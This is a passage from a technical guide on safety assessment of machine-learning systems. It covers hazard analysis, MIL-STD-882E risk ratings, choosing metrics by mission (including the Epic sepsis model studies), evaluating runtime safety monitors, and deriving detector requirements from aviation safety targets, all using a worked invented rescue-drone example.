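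Analysts who start without a list can miss known hazards. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) provides one, mainly for deep neural networks. Its first entry is an inadequate specification of the ODD, which limits testing and makes it harder to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Each entry is labelled with the level at which the hazard arises, which helps analysts decide who should act. For example, the developer is mainly responsible for a hazard in the AI system itself, while a hazard that affects the whole application also needs experts from the field. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* uses broad, overlapping categories to prompt assessors, and suggests adding examples from catalogues in other fields, such as MITRE ATT&CK in cybersecurity.

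Language models can also draft an analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models from four vendors to carry out STPA. For hardware systems such as automatic emergency braking, the models produced lists of seven to thirteen losses. The lists shared core themes, including death and injury in collisions, damage to property, financial cost and the loss of operators' trust, so they are usable as a first draft. But losses are the easiest part of STPA, and models trained on similar text may well overlook the same things. When the researchers used the tool to analyse itself, the hazards it listed included invented safety standards and undisclosed differences between runs.

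Past accidents are another source. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors (GM), struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had already hit. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It stopped with a rear wheel on her leg, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). She was injured but survived.

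GM commissioned an analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) lists three errors by the car that the analysis identified. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. As a result, it drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

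In STPA terms, the car's decision to keep moving after the impact was an unsafe control action. Moving on after a light scrape can be sensible, since a stopped car blocks traffic, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. An analyst who stops at the collision won't consider what the car does next.

In a separate reconstruction of the crash, Koopman (2024) points out that Exponent's report and a second outside investigation both excluded safety engineering from their scope. The two investigations are therefore poor evidence of whether Cruise had considered this hazard beforehand.

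The drone could have a similar problem. Its fallback when it leaves the ODD is to climb back to 30 metres and wait. If the drone has just landed on somebody and a strap from its load has caught on them, climbing could drag them. The team should add a hazard for the moments after a contact, and test what the drone does when it touches something during a descent.

### Rating severity and probability

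STPA is a worst-case method with no estimate of how likely each hazard is, so the team needs another way to decide which hazards to deal with first. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, provides a common scheme. It has four severity categories, defined here by the harm to people:

- **Catastrophic:** death or permanent total disability.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital.
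- **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one working day.
- **Negligible:** a lesser injury.

Probability refers to the life of the item. A *frequent* event is likely to occur often, a *probable* one will occur several times, and an *occasional* one is likely to occur at some time. A *remote* event is unlikely but possible, and an *improbable* one is so unlikely that engineers can assume it will not happen. A further level, "eliminated", is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

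| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Revision E still appears to be in force. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* lists it as current with one change, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence acquisition, dates the text 27 September 2023. The Department of the Air Force (2026) also refers to it in a supplement issued on 1 May. A working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, according to slides published by the NDIA, a US defence industry association. The Air Force was to prepare and publish a Revision F in increments, subject to a recommendation and formal approval.

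The team can rate the drone's risk with the earlier estimate, which multiplies exposure by the miss rate and by the chance that a miss causes harm. Suppose the detector has 90 per cent recall in both missions and the drone stays in service for five years.

The figures in this example are invented. In mission A, the drone flies over the missing person on 30 searches a year and misses the person on three. One miss in 1,000 leads to a death while search parties walk every sector, but this rises to one in five if the search leader starts to drop sectors. In mission B, somebody is within the 10-metre circle at 10 landings a year. The detector misses the person at one of these landings, and one miss in five leads to a death.

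| Fatal event after a miss | Expected in five years | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission A, search parties walk every sector | 0.015 | Remote | Serious |
| Mission A, search leader drops sectors | 3 | Probable | High |
| Mission B, single check at 30 metres | 1 | Occasional | High |

The detector has the same recall in every row. In mission A, the search leader's habit alone raises the risk from serious to high. The two high ratings need different remedies. The service can deal with one by making search parties walk every sector again, but the other needs a change to the landing procedure. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that MIL-STD-882E barely defines which mitigation strategies suit each level of risk, and proposes using the road vehicle standard ISO 26262 alongside it.

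### Errors that come in clusters

The rating for mission B depends on an average miss rate of 10 per cent. Suppose the team tries to lower the risk by checking the landing spot five times during the descent. If the misses were independent, the probability of all five checks failing would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With the same exposure, the expected rate of fatal accidents would fall from one in five years to one in 50,000 years.

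But suppose the detector finds everyone except people under foil blankets, who make up one in ten of the people on the landing spot. Its recall is still 90 per cent. If the casualty under the blanket stays there, all five checks miss the same person, and the expected rate remains one fatal accident in five years. The risk differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two cases, although the average miss rate is the same.

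Clusters like this are a realistic worry, given the National Academies' point about errors on rare cases. The average also doesn't show that the risk in this example falls entirely on injured people, who are the least able to move out of the way. The team should therefore estimate the miss rate separately for each important condition in the mission statement, such as posture and covering. It should also test whether repeated checks of the same person tend to fail together before counting them as separate protection.

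### Rating the software by how much it controls

Ordinary software causes a related difficulty. Engineers can often measure the rate at which hardware breaks down, but a faulty program fails whenever the conditions for its fault arise, which may be regularly or never. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities depend on an assumption of random failure that fits neither software nor people. A trained model does have a measurable error rate, but only for a particular set of test data.

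For this reason, engineers who follow MIL-STD-882E also rate software by how much control it has over the hazard. There are five *software control categories*:

1. **Autonomous.** The software controls something hazardous, and nobody can reliably step in before an accident.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software has similar control, but there is time for an independent safeguard to intervene.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** Other independent protections exist against the same hazard.
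4. **Influential.** The software provides information that people use, but they don't have to act on it to prevent an accident.
5. **No safety impact.**

The category and the severity together give a *software criticality index*. The index determines the level of rigour, which is the set of analysis and testing tasks the team must complete. Index 1 requires the most work. For a catastrophic hazard, autonomous and semi-autonomous software get index 1, redundant fault tolerant software gets index 2, and influential software gets index 3.

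In mission A, the detector is influential as long as search parties walk every sector, so its index is 3. If the search leader uses the detector to decide which sectors to skip, that category no longer fits and the team has to rate the detector again. In mission B, engineers could disagree about whether a busy caller with an abort button makes the software semi-autonomous or leaves it autonomous, but the index is 1 in either case.

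Index 1 is a problem for machine learning because it requires analysis of the code itself, including tests of how each condition in a decision affects the outcome. A neural network's behaviour comes from its trained parameters, so tests of the few decisions in its code reveal little. Testers also cannot try every possible input, because this would take too long even for small systems. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing all the required tasks would probably be impossible for a machine learning function that could cause a catastrophic hazard. They recommend giving the function less control, so that it falls into the redundant fault tolerant category with index 2.

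For mission B, this means a second protection that doesn't depend on the detector. The team might add a heat sensor and a simple rule that the drone stops if anything warm is within the circle. That would probably catch a rescuer walking in. But a foil blanket keeps body heat in, so it could hide a casualty from the heat sensor as well as the detector, and both protections would fail in the case that matters most. A better safeguard might be a marked landing spot well away from the casualty, with a person who watches it and holds down a button throughout the descent, though the service would have to spare somebody for the job.

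The software control category measures how much control the software has, not how well it performs, so a good detector and a poor one in the same role get the same index. Completing the required tasks doesn't show that a model makes few enough errors, so the team still needs a limit on errors.

### How much risk is acceptable

Once a risk has been rated "serious", someone still has to decide whether to accept it. For US defence programmes, a separate instruction defines who has the authority to do so. The team also has to write down what it is aiming for, known as its *risk acceptance criteria*, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for these.

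The team can use an existing system as the benchmark and require the new one to do at least as well, or better by a stated margin. For mission A, the benchmark is a search on foot without a drone. The drone may be acceptable despite its "serious" rating, because a missed person is no worse off than before as long as search parties still walk every sector. For mission B, the alternative is to carry the supplies up on foot, which takes longer and exposes the carriers to falls. But who bears the risk matters as well as the total harm, and the drone moves some of the risk from trained rescuers to casualties and bystanders, who may not have agreed to it.

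Using an existing standard, such as aviation's numerical targets for different severities of failure, avoids arguments over how much risk is acceptable, provided the standard was written for a comparable use. A limit for an airliner on a prepared runway may be a poor guide for a small drone on a hillside.

**The people who know or use the system** may rely on the physics of the situation, law and ethics, their own experience, or failures of similar systems. For example, a mountain rescuer can say how close is too close for a landing drone, and a lawyer can say what the service owes a passing walker. Their views can conflict, so the team should record who held which view and why it chose its limit.

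A comparison with human performance also needs a reliable way to decide who was right. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model for reading retinal images, which set the correct answers first by a majority vote of three specialists and then by having the specialists discuss their disagreements until they agreed. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when measured against the second set of answers. A limit such as "no worse than a specialist" can therefore shift when the team changes how it labels the test data.

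Society lets a helicopter pilot judge whether a landing spot is "clear enough" because the pilot is accountable for the decision. When a model takes over the task, somebody has to define "clear enough" during design, using measures such as distance in metres, time in seconds and the number of people the model fails to detect. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts and developers to need several rounds of discussion to agree on the definition.

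## Choosing metrics that fit the use

Before a team can set a limit on errors, it has to decide which number the limit applies to. Testers calculate a *performance metric*, such as recall, from the outputs of the model or the system. A *mission measure* is a number for how well or how safely the mission itself went, such as how often the drone flew over the missing person and nobody noticed. Testers can calculate recall from stored images in an afternoon, but it may take years of searches to measure how often people go unnoticed, so testers need performance metrics that can stand in for the mission measures.

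Often they simply reuse the developer's metrics. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that the two groups have different aims. Developers want the best performance on representative data, while testers want to know whether the system meets its users' needs. There are established metrics for how well a model has learned, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of none for how safely and reliably it would work in its real surroundings. A team has to put these together for its own mission, and six principles help:

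1. Every metric should trace to a hazard or a mission measure. Otherwise nobody can say what a better score would change.
2. The team should weight errors by what they cost in this use, because the same error can be trivial in one mission and fatal in another.
3. Base rates should come from the mission. Test sets usually contain far more real cases than the mission does, which makes precision look too high.
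4. Testers should report the worst cases separately from the average, because a good average can hide them.
5. Testers should split the results by operating condition, because errors tend to cluster in a few conditions.
6. Somebody should compare the training objective with the metric, because training improves only what the objective rewards.

### From hazards to metrics

For the invented drone, the team can go through the four hazards from the STPA analysis and write down a mission measure and a performance metric for each:

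| Hazard | Mission measure | Performance metric |
|---|---|---|
| A1: the search leaves out a sector while the missing person is in it | Searches in which the drone flies over the person and nobody notices | Recall per person flown over |
| A2: a search party is on steep ground where nobody needs it | Needless climbs per search | False marks per search that remain after the operator's review |
| B1: the drone is descending with a person within 10 metres of the touchdown point | Descents onto an occupied spot per 1,000 landings | Recall per landing for anyone within 16 metres, and the delay before the report |
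| B2: the casualty needs the supplies and the drone has not delivered them | Minutes by which supplies arrive late | Share of clear spots where the detector marks somebody |

The Department of Defense wants the system's users to help define metrics at this level. A developer may still need other numbers, such as how tightly the detector's boxes fit around people, to find faults in the model. But a number that doesn't belong in the table shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

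The table does not cover how to score each output. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) offers a procedure for choosing metrics in medical and biological image analysis. A large international consortium developed it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions to reach a consensus.

The user begins with a *problem fingerprint*, a structured description of everything about the problem that affects the choice of metric. It records whether the outline, volume or centre of an object matters most, how large and complex the objects are, how rare they are in the data, and whether the correct output can be empty. The user also assigns the problem to one of four categories: labelling a whole image, finding objects, labelling every pixel, or outlining each object separately. The user then follows a decision tree for that category to a small set of suitable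 metrics, with warnings about known pitfalls. Finally, the user receives guidance on applying the metrics to a particular dataset.

The drone's two missions use the same detector but arguably belong in different categories. Mission A, the hillside search, requires finding objects, because a search party has to know where to go. In mission B, the landing, the flight software only needs a yes-or-no answer for the whole area around the touchdown point.

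Maier-Hein and colleagues designed the procedure to prevent three kinds of mistake, and the drone team could make all of them:

- **Choosing the wrong category.** If testers score the share of pixels labelled correctly, a person close to the camera counts for much more than a distant one. The detector could miss the distant person completely and still score well.
- **Choosing a metric that doesn't suit the objects.** The Dice coefficient is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of the areas. If a person covers 4 by 4 pixels and the detector's box is one pixel too far to the left, the score is 0.75. For a person of 40 by 40 pixels, the same slip gives 0.975. A search party would find either person equally easily.
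- **Averaging the data in the wrong way.** Suppose one sunny flight supplies 900 images with 98 per cent recall, and nine other flights supply 100 images between them with 60 per cent. Recall over all the images is 94 per cent, but the average over flights is 64 per cent.

The procedure is based on expert consensus, and its worked examples are biomedical, though Maier-Hein and colleagues expect it to suit other kinds of image analysis. It selects metrics but doesn't set a minimum acceptable score. It also depends on an accurate fingerprint, which for the drone would come mostly from the mission statement.

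### Base rates from the mission

Suppose the developer has improved the drone's detector, which now has a recall of 95 per cent and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of empty inputs. For mission A, the software cuts each picture into small tiles, and 1 tile in 1,000 shows a person. For mission B, callers now keep people behind a marked line, as version 1.1 of the mission statement requires. Somebody is on the landing spot at 1 landing in 50, down from 1 in 20. Each landing counts as one case, with all its checks taken together. As before, all the drone's figures are invented.

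| | Mission A: 100,000 tiles | Mission B: 1,000 landings |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a person | 100 | 20 |
| Found | 95 | 19 |
| Missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 49 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The same detector would have a precision of 95 per cent on a test set in which half the tiles show a person, so the team has to recalculate precision with the mission's base rate.

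Whether a precision of 1.9 per cent is good enough for mission A depends on the operator. If 100,000 tiles come from one day's search and each mark takes five seconds to review, the 5,090 marks take about seven hours, which is most of a volunteer's shift. For half the marks to be real at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The five missed tiles may matter less, because pictures overlap and the operator needs only one of the dozens of tiles in which the same person can appear.

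In mission B, precision is much higher, but the result is worse. The drone descends onto an occupied spot once in 1,000 landings, or once every five years at 200 landings a year. Suppose the rescue service sets an illustrative target of no more than one such descent in 100,000 landings. With somebody present at 1 landing in 50, the highest acceptable miss rate is

(1/100,000) ÷ (1/50) = 0.0005.

Recall would have to be at least 99.95 per cent, a hundredth of the detector's current misses. If callers stopped keeping people back and the base rate returned to 1 in 20, the requirement would rise to 99.98 per cent. A detector needs recall this high if it is the only protection, but other safeguards in the system can lower the requirement.

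### Weighting errors by their cost

Accuracy is 95 per cent in both missions because it counts a descent onto a person and a needless ten-second hover as one error each. The *F1 score* is a common alternative. It is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The Department of Defense objects that F1 gives precision and recall equal importance, although decision makers in most real missions would prefer one model over another with the same F1. A detector with 99 per cent recall and 50 per cent precision has an F1 of 0.66, as does one with 50 per cent recall and 99 per cent precision. Over 1,000 landings with 20 people on the spot, the detector with high recall would miss 0.2 people on average, and the other would miss 10.

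Precision and recall also leave out true negatives. In mission B, a true negative is a clear spot that the detector reports as clear, and these are the spots where landings deliver supplies. The Department of Defense warns that both metrics may be misleading when true negatives matter to the mission.

*Net benefit* includes the relative cost of the errors. Vickers and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as part of *decision curve analysis*, a method for judging medical tests and predictions, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*. Suppose that acting on a real case brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a false alarm has a cost *C*. If the probability of a real case is *p*, acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The two sides are equal at the *threshold probability*, *p*ₜ, where a decision maker would be indifferent between acting and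 not acting. It follows that *C*/*B* = *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ). For *n* cases with *TP* true positives and *FP* false positives,

net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ).

In an example from *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a threshold probability (*p*ₜ) of 5 per cent means that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating a patient unnecessarily. More generally, if a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, *p*ₜ is 1/(*k* + 1).

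*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares a test's net benefit with that of two defaults, acting in every case and never acting. A test is useful only if its net benefit is higher than both. For mission A, suppose the search leader thinks one true mark justifies reviewing 100 false ones. Each false mark then counts for a hundredth of a true one, and the detector scores 95 − 49.95, or about 45, over the 100,000 tiles (0.00045 per tile). Reviewing no tiles scores 0 and reviewing all of them scores −899, so the detector is worth having. But if the leader thinks a true mark justifies reviewing only 20 false ones, the detector scores −155 and the operator would do better without it. The break-even point is about 53 false marks for each true one.

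For mission B, acting means cancelling the landing and carrying the supplies on foot. For simplicity, suppose that every mark leads to a cancellation. If a descent onto a person is more than about 930 times as bad as a needless cancellation, cancelling every landing has a higher net benefit than using the detector. A rescue service might well judge a descent onto a person to be that much worse, and if so, it shouldn't fly the mission with this detector.

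The team may struggle to agree on the ratio. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that gains and losses are unknown and impossible to measure in most applications. Analysts therefore plot net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities to see whether the conclusion changes. Net benefit also adds all gains and losses together, so enough saved walks up the hill can outweigh a crushed bystander. If an error can kill someone, the team needs a separate limit on that error.

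### The area under the curve

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Testers can plot recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold, which gives a *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

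The Department of Defense presents the ROC curve as a way to see the trade-off and does not criticise the area under it. That area can mislead because it includes thresholds nobody would use, such as one at which the drone refuses half of all clear landing spots, and because it does not depend on the base rate. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, says that clinical use requires recall and precision as well, measured at the alarm thresholds hospitals use.

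Predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a well-documented example. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

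The model had an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 per cent, even though it raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18 per cent of the total. Recall was therefore 33 per cent and precision about 12 per cent, so clinicians would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Part of the difference came from what Epic counted as a success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whom clinicians have already recognised, which doesn't help anyone. A better measure of the mission is the number of patients the model finds whom clinicians would otherwise treat late.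 Wong and colleagues found that the model identified 183 such patients, 7 per cent of those with sepsis. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

These results are now history for many hospitals. Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can adjust to its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at all of them. To compare the sites, the researchers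 chose the threshold at each one that gave a recall of 60 per cent:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Precision | Alarm threshold (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but an alarm in Oregon is more likely to be real because sepsis is more than three times as common there. A hospital that chose between models by AUC alone would not know how many false alarms its nurses would face.

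The 60 per cent also excludes some patients. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count. These were 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers recall there to about 42 per cent. The study may also overstate accuracy, because alerts can prompt clinicians to order the antibiotics and cultures that form part of the definition of sepsis. It did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

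What counts as one case can change the result. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version of the sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they counted each stay as one case, the AUC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they scored the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

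Scoring by stay makes the model look better than it is because, for patients with sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. But the results of scoring by prediction depend on how far ahead the model has to predict, and the four-site study found a smaller drop with a 12-hour window, to between 0.75 and 0.85. Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local adjustment, which may explain some of the difference. A nurse who has to respond to each alert needs the figure per alert, while a hospital that puts patients on a watchlist might reasonably use the figure per stay.

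### Averages, worst cases and conditions

Some outputs are numbers, such as the distance between a person and the touchdown point. Suppose one model is wrong by 1 metre in each of ten estimates, and another is exact nine times and wrong by 10 metres once. The mean absolute error is 1 metre for both. The mean squared error is 1 for the first model and 10 for the second, because squaring penalises large errors more heavily. A 10-metre error hardly matters to a search party, but in mission B it could place someone who is under the drone outside the 10-metre circle.

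The Department of Defense warns that extreme outliers are not unusual in machine learning, especially for inputs unlike most of the training data. Traditional statistics often assumes that such large errors are rare. Developers can train a model to reduce its largest error, but this usually increases the average error, so a report that gives only the average would make the model look worse. The largest error found in testing may not be the largest possible, so testers should deliberately search for bad cases and report how thoroughly they searched.

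Splitting results by condition shows where errors occur. Tuttle and colleagues found an overall recall of 62 per cent, but recall was 67 per cent for patients over 69 and only 35 per cent for those under 34. Precision was lower for the oldest group, at 14 per cent, than for the youngest, at 23 per cent. The youngest group included only 54 cases of sepsis, so its recall is uncertain, but a hospital for young adults would still have reason to run its own test.

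Average recall depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the drone's detector has 98 per cent recall on snow-free ground and 88 per cent in patchy snow. If snow affects 15 of the 50 searches a year, average recall weighted by that frequency is 95 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the test images showed snow, average recall in the test report would be 97.5 per cent.

Testers should first split the results by the conditions that the hazard analysis identified, because splitting them by every condition would leave too few cases in each group to judge.

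### Checking the training objective

During training, a program adjusts the model to improve its score on an *objective function*, a formula the developer chooses. The Department of Defense points out that this formula is the program's only guidance on which outputs are desirable. The department wants testers to find out what the formula is and compare it with the trade-offs in the mission. In its view, using a wrong metric can do more harm than using no metric.

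For example, the drone's developer might give every missed person the same penalty. If nearly all the training images show people standing, the model can improve its score by getting better at detecting standing people while still missing casualties on the ground. Lowering the alarm threshold later might catch some of those casualties, but with many more false alarms. It would be better to add images of people lying down or increase the penalty for missing them.

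Testers should ask the developer which metrics it used in training and evaluation, how it divided the data between the two, and which measures matter in use but played no part in training. They should include at least one such measure in their own tests. If they report only the metric the developer tried to maximise, a high score may show that training worked but not that its aim was right.

### Measuring a safety monitor

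A *safety monitor* is a separate check that runs while the model is in use and stops or changes the system's action when an error seems likely. For mission B, a monitor could measure blur in the camera image and send the drone back up if the lens seems to have fogged. A monitor that cancelled every landing would prevent every descent onto a person but would be useless, so the team has to measure how many safe landings the monitor cancels as well as how many dangerous ones it prevents.

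Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics. They give the system a safety score *S* and a mission score *M* for what happens after each output, then average these differences over the inputs in the ODD:

- **Safety gain**, the harm avoided: *S* with the monitor minus *S* without it.
- **Residual hazard**, the harm remaining: *S* with a perfect model minus *S* with the monitor.
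- **Availability cost**, the mission time or performance lost: *M* without the monitor minus *M* with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. Nobody can calculate all the consequences of an output exactly, so a team uses a simulation or a labelled test set and has to state how it assigns the scores.

Guerin and colleagues showed how much this choice matters with a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or a detection appeared implausibly. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the monitor in two ways:

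| What counts as success | Harm avoided | Harm remaining | Mission time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching the detector's errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

If success means catching errors, the monitor removes three-quarters of the hazard with little downside, but if it means preventing accidents, the monitor prevents only half of them and the car loses 80 per cent of its driving time. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, partly because only about eight accidents occurred without the monitor, in 15 per cent of runs. The simulation also ended the drive after any emergency stop, so a car that could set off again after a false alarm would lose less time.

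A monitor's false alarms can also be dangerous. In another experiment, a drone that had lost track of its position had to choose an emergency landing area in a town. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured by whether it rejected unsafe areas, but only 0.108 when measured by where the drone finally came down. If the monitor rejected every area, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was, so rejecting a good area could make it land somewhere worse.

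The rescue drone has a similar problem because of hazard B2. Suppose that, over 100,000 landings, the blur monitor reduces descents onto an occupied spot from 100 to 40 but cancels 3,000 landings on clear ground. If one such descent in five kills somebody, as in the earlier risk estimate, the monitor prevents 12 deaths. But if one cancelled delivery in 250 leads to a casualty's death, the cancellations also cause 12 deaths, so the monitor saves no lives overall.

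## Setting the model's threshold from a safety target

After choosing a metric, developers still have to decide how good the score must be. For the invented rescue drone, a target of one descent onto a person in 100,000 landings led to a limit of one miss in 2,000 occupied landings. But developers train and test a detector on single images, so they have to convert the limit per landing into a limit per image. Aviation developers face the same problem. *AI Safety* (2025) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in its guidance, asks developers to link their performance metrics to the safety assessment, and the paper makes that link for a yes-or-no classifier.

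*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a fuller example, a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the ground ahead, a neural network looks for the sign in each image, and ordinary software raises an alert once the network has found it in enough images. The paper derives requirements for the network but doesn't test a network against them.

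### Safety targets in aviation

A *quantitative safety objective* is the highest acceptable average probability of a harmful event, usually per hour of flight. The worse the event, the lower the limit. For large helicopters in Europe, the limits are:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, several deaths | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or severe injuries | 1 in 10,000,000 |
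| Major | Injuries, much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |

A missing "No Entry" alert counts as minor, because the pilots look for the signs themselves and the alert only helps if something has distracted them. The rating would change if the system had a different role. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann grades a similar runway sign classifier by *development assurance level*, which sets how rigorous the development has to be, from E (least) to A (most). The classifier gets level D if it assists a pilot, C if it acts as a safety monitor that can trigger an emergency stop, and A or B if it works autonomously.

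The minor rating depends on pilots continuing to look. If they come to rely on the alert, as the search leader who dropped sectors did, the rating and any number derived from it are no longer valid. Pai also leaves out the system's ability to brake automatically, which could well deserve a higher severity rating.

### Twelve images for each sign

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 metres a second. The system has to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft by at most 6 metres per second squared. Pai takes these figures from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, along with a window of 12 images, and doesn't repeat how one leads to the other. If the aircraft has to stop before it reaches the sign, the arithmetic is:

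- Distance covered while the pilot reacts: 15.43 × 3 = 46.3 metres.
- Distance covered while braking: 15.43² / (2 × 6) = 19.8 metres.
- Distance left for detection: 85 − 46.3 − 19.8 = 18.9 metres.

The aircraft covers 18.9 metres in about 1.2 seconds. Twelve images fit into that time if the network processes about ten a second.

The window depends heavily on these figures. A pilot who takes 3.5 seconds to react leaves 0.7 seconds for detection, enough for seven images. If a wet surface cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, there is time for only five images. At 3 metres per second squared, the aircraft would need 86 metres to react and stop, so it would pass the sign even if the network recognised it at once. No improvement to the network could prevent that, so the team would have to lower the taxiing speed or detect signs from further away.

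### Dividing the target with a fault tree

A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and breaks it down into the failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures is enough to cause the event, their probabilities roughly add up, so engineers can give each part of the system a share of the total probability allowed.

For the sign system, the top event in the fault tree is a faulty alert, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 flight hours. The fault could lie in the cockpit warning system, in the controller that decides when to alert, or in the detection component that feeds the controller. Following aviation practice, Pai leaves programming errors in the ordinary software out of the tree and groups random hardware failures into one entry.

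The earlier safety assessment allowed the detection component to miss signs at a rate of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Over an average flight of four hours, this is 1 in 10,000 per hour, a tenth of the total. An aircraft meets an average of two "No Entry" signs per flight, which halves the limit to 2 in 10,000. Pai describes this limit as both per flight and per taxi operation. The second fits the calculation if the aircraft meets one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

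Pai also corrects the earlier tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as equivalent to losing the alert function. An alert can also fail to appear when all the equipment is working, because the network doesn't recognise the sign.

### A failure probability for a fixed model

Conventional fault trees give probabilities only to hardware failures. Software doesn't fail at random, so aviation standards avoid giving it failure probabilities and instead require a more rigorous development process when the consequences of failure are worse. Pai departs from this practice by entering a probability for the detection component.

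The network in the example no longer learns once it is in use, so the same image always gets the same answer. Pai locates the randomness in the images instead. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the network gives a wrong answer to image *x* and 0 if the answer is right, and let Pr(*x*) be the probability that the image occurs in use. Then

probability of failure = the sum of *e*(*x*) × Pr(*x*) over all possible images.

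A network's probability of failure depends on its mission as well as on the network itself. Suppose a network fails whenever low sun shines into the camera, and only then. If that happens in 5 per cent of the images at one airport and 20 per cent at another, the same network has a failure probability of 0.05 at the first and 0.2 at the second.

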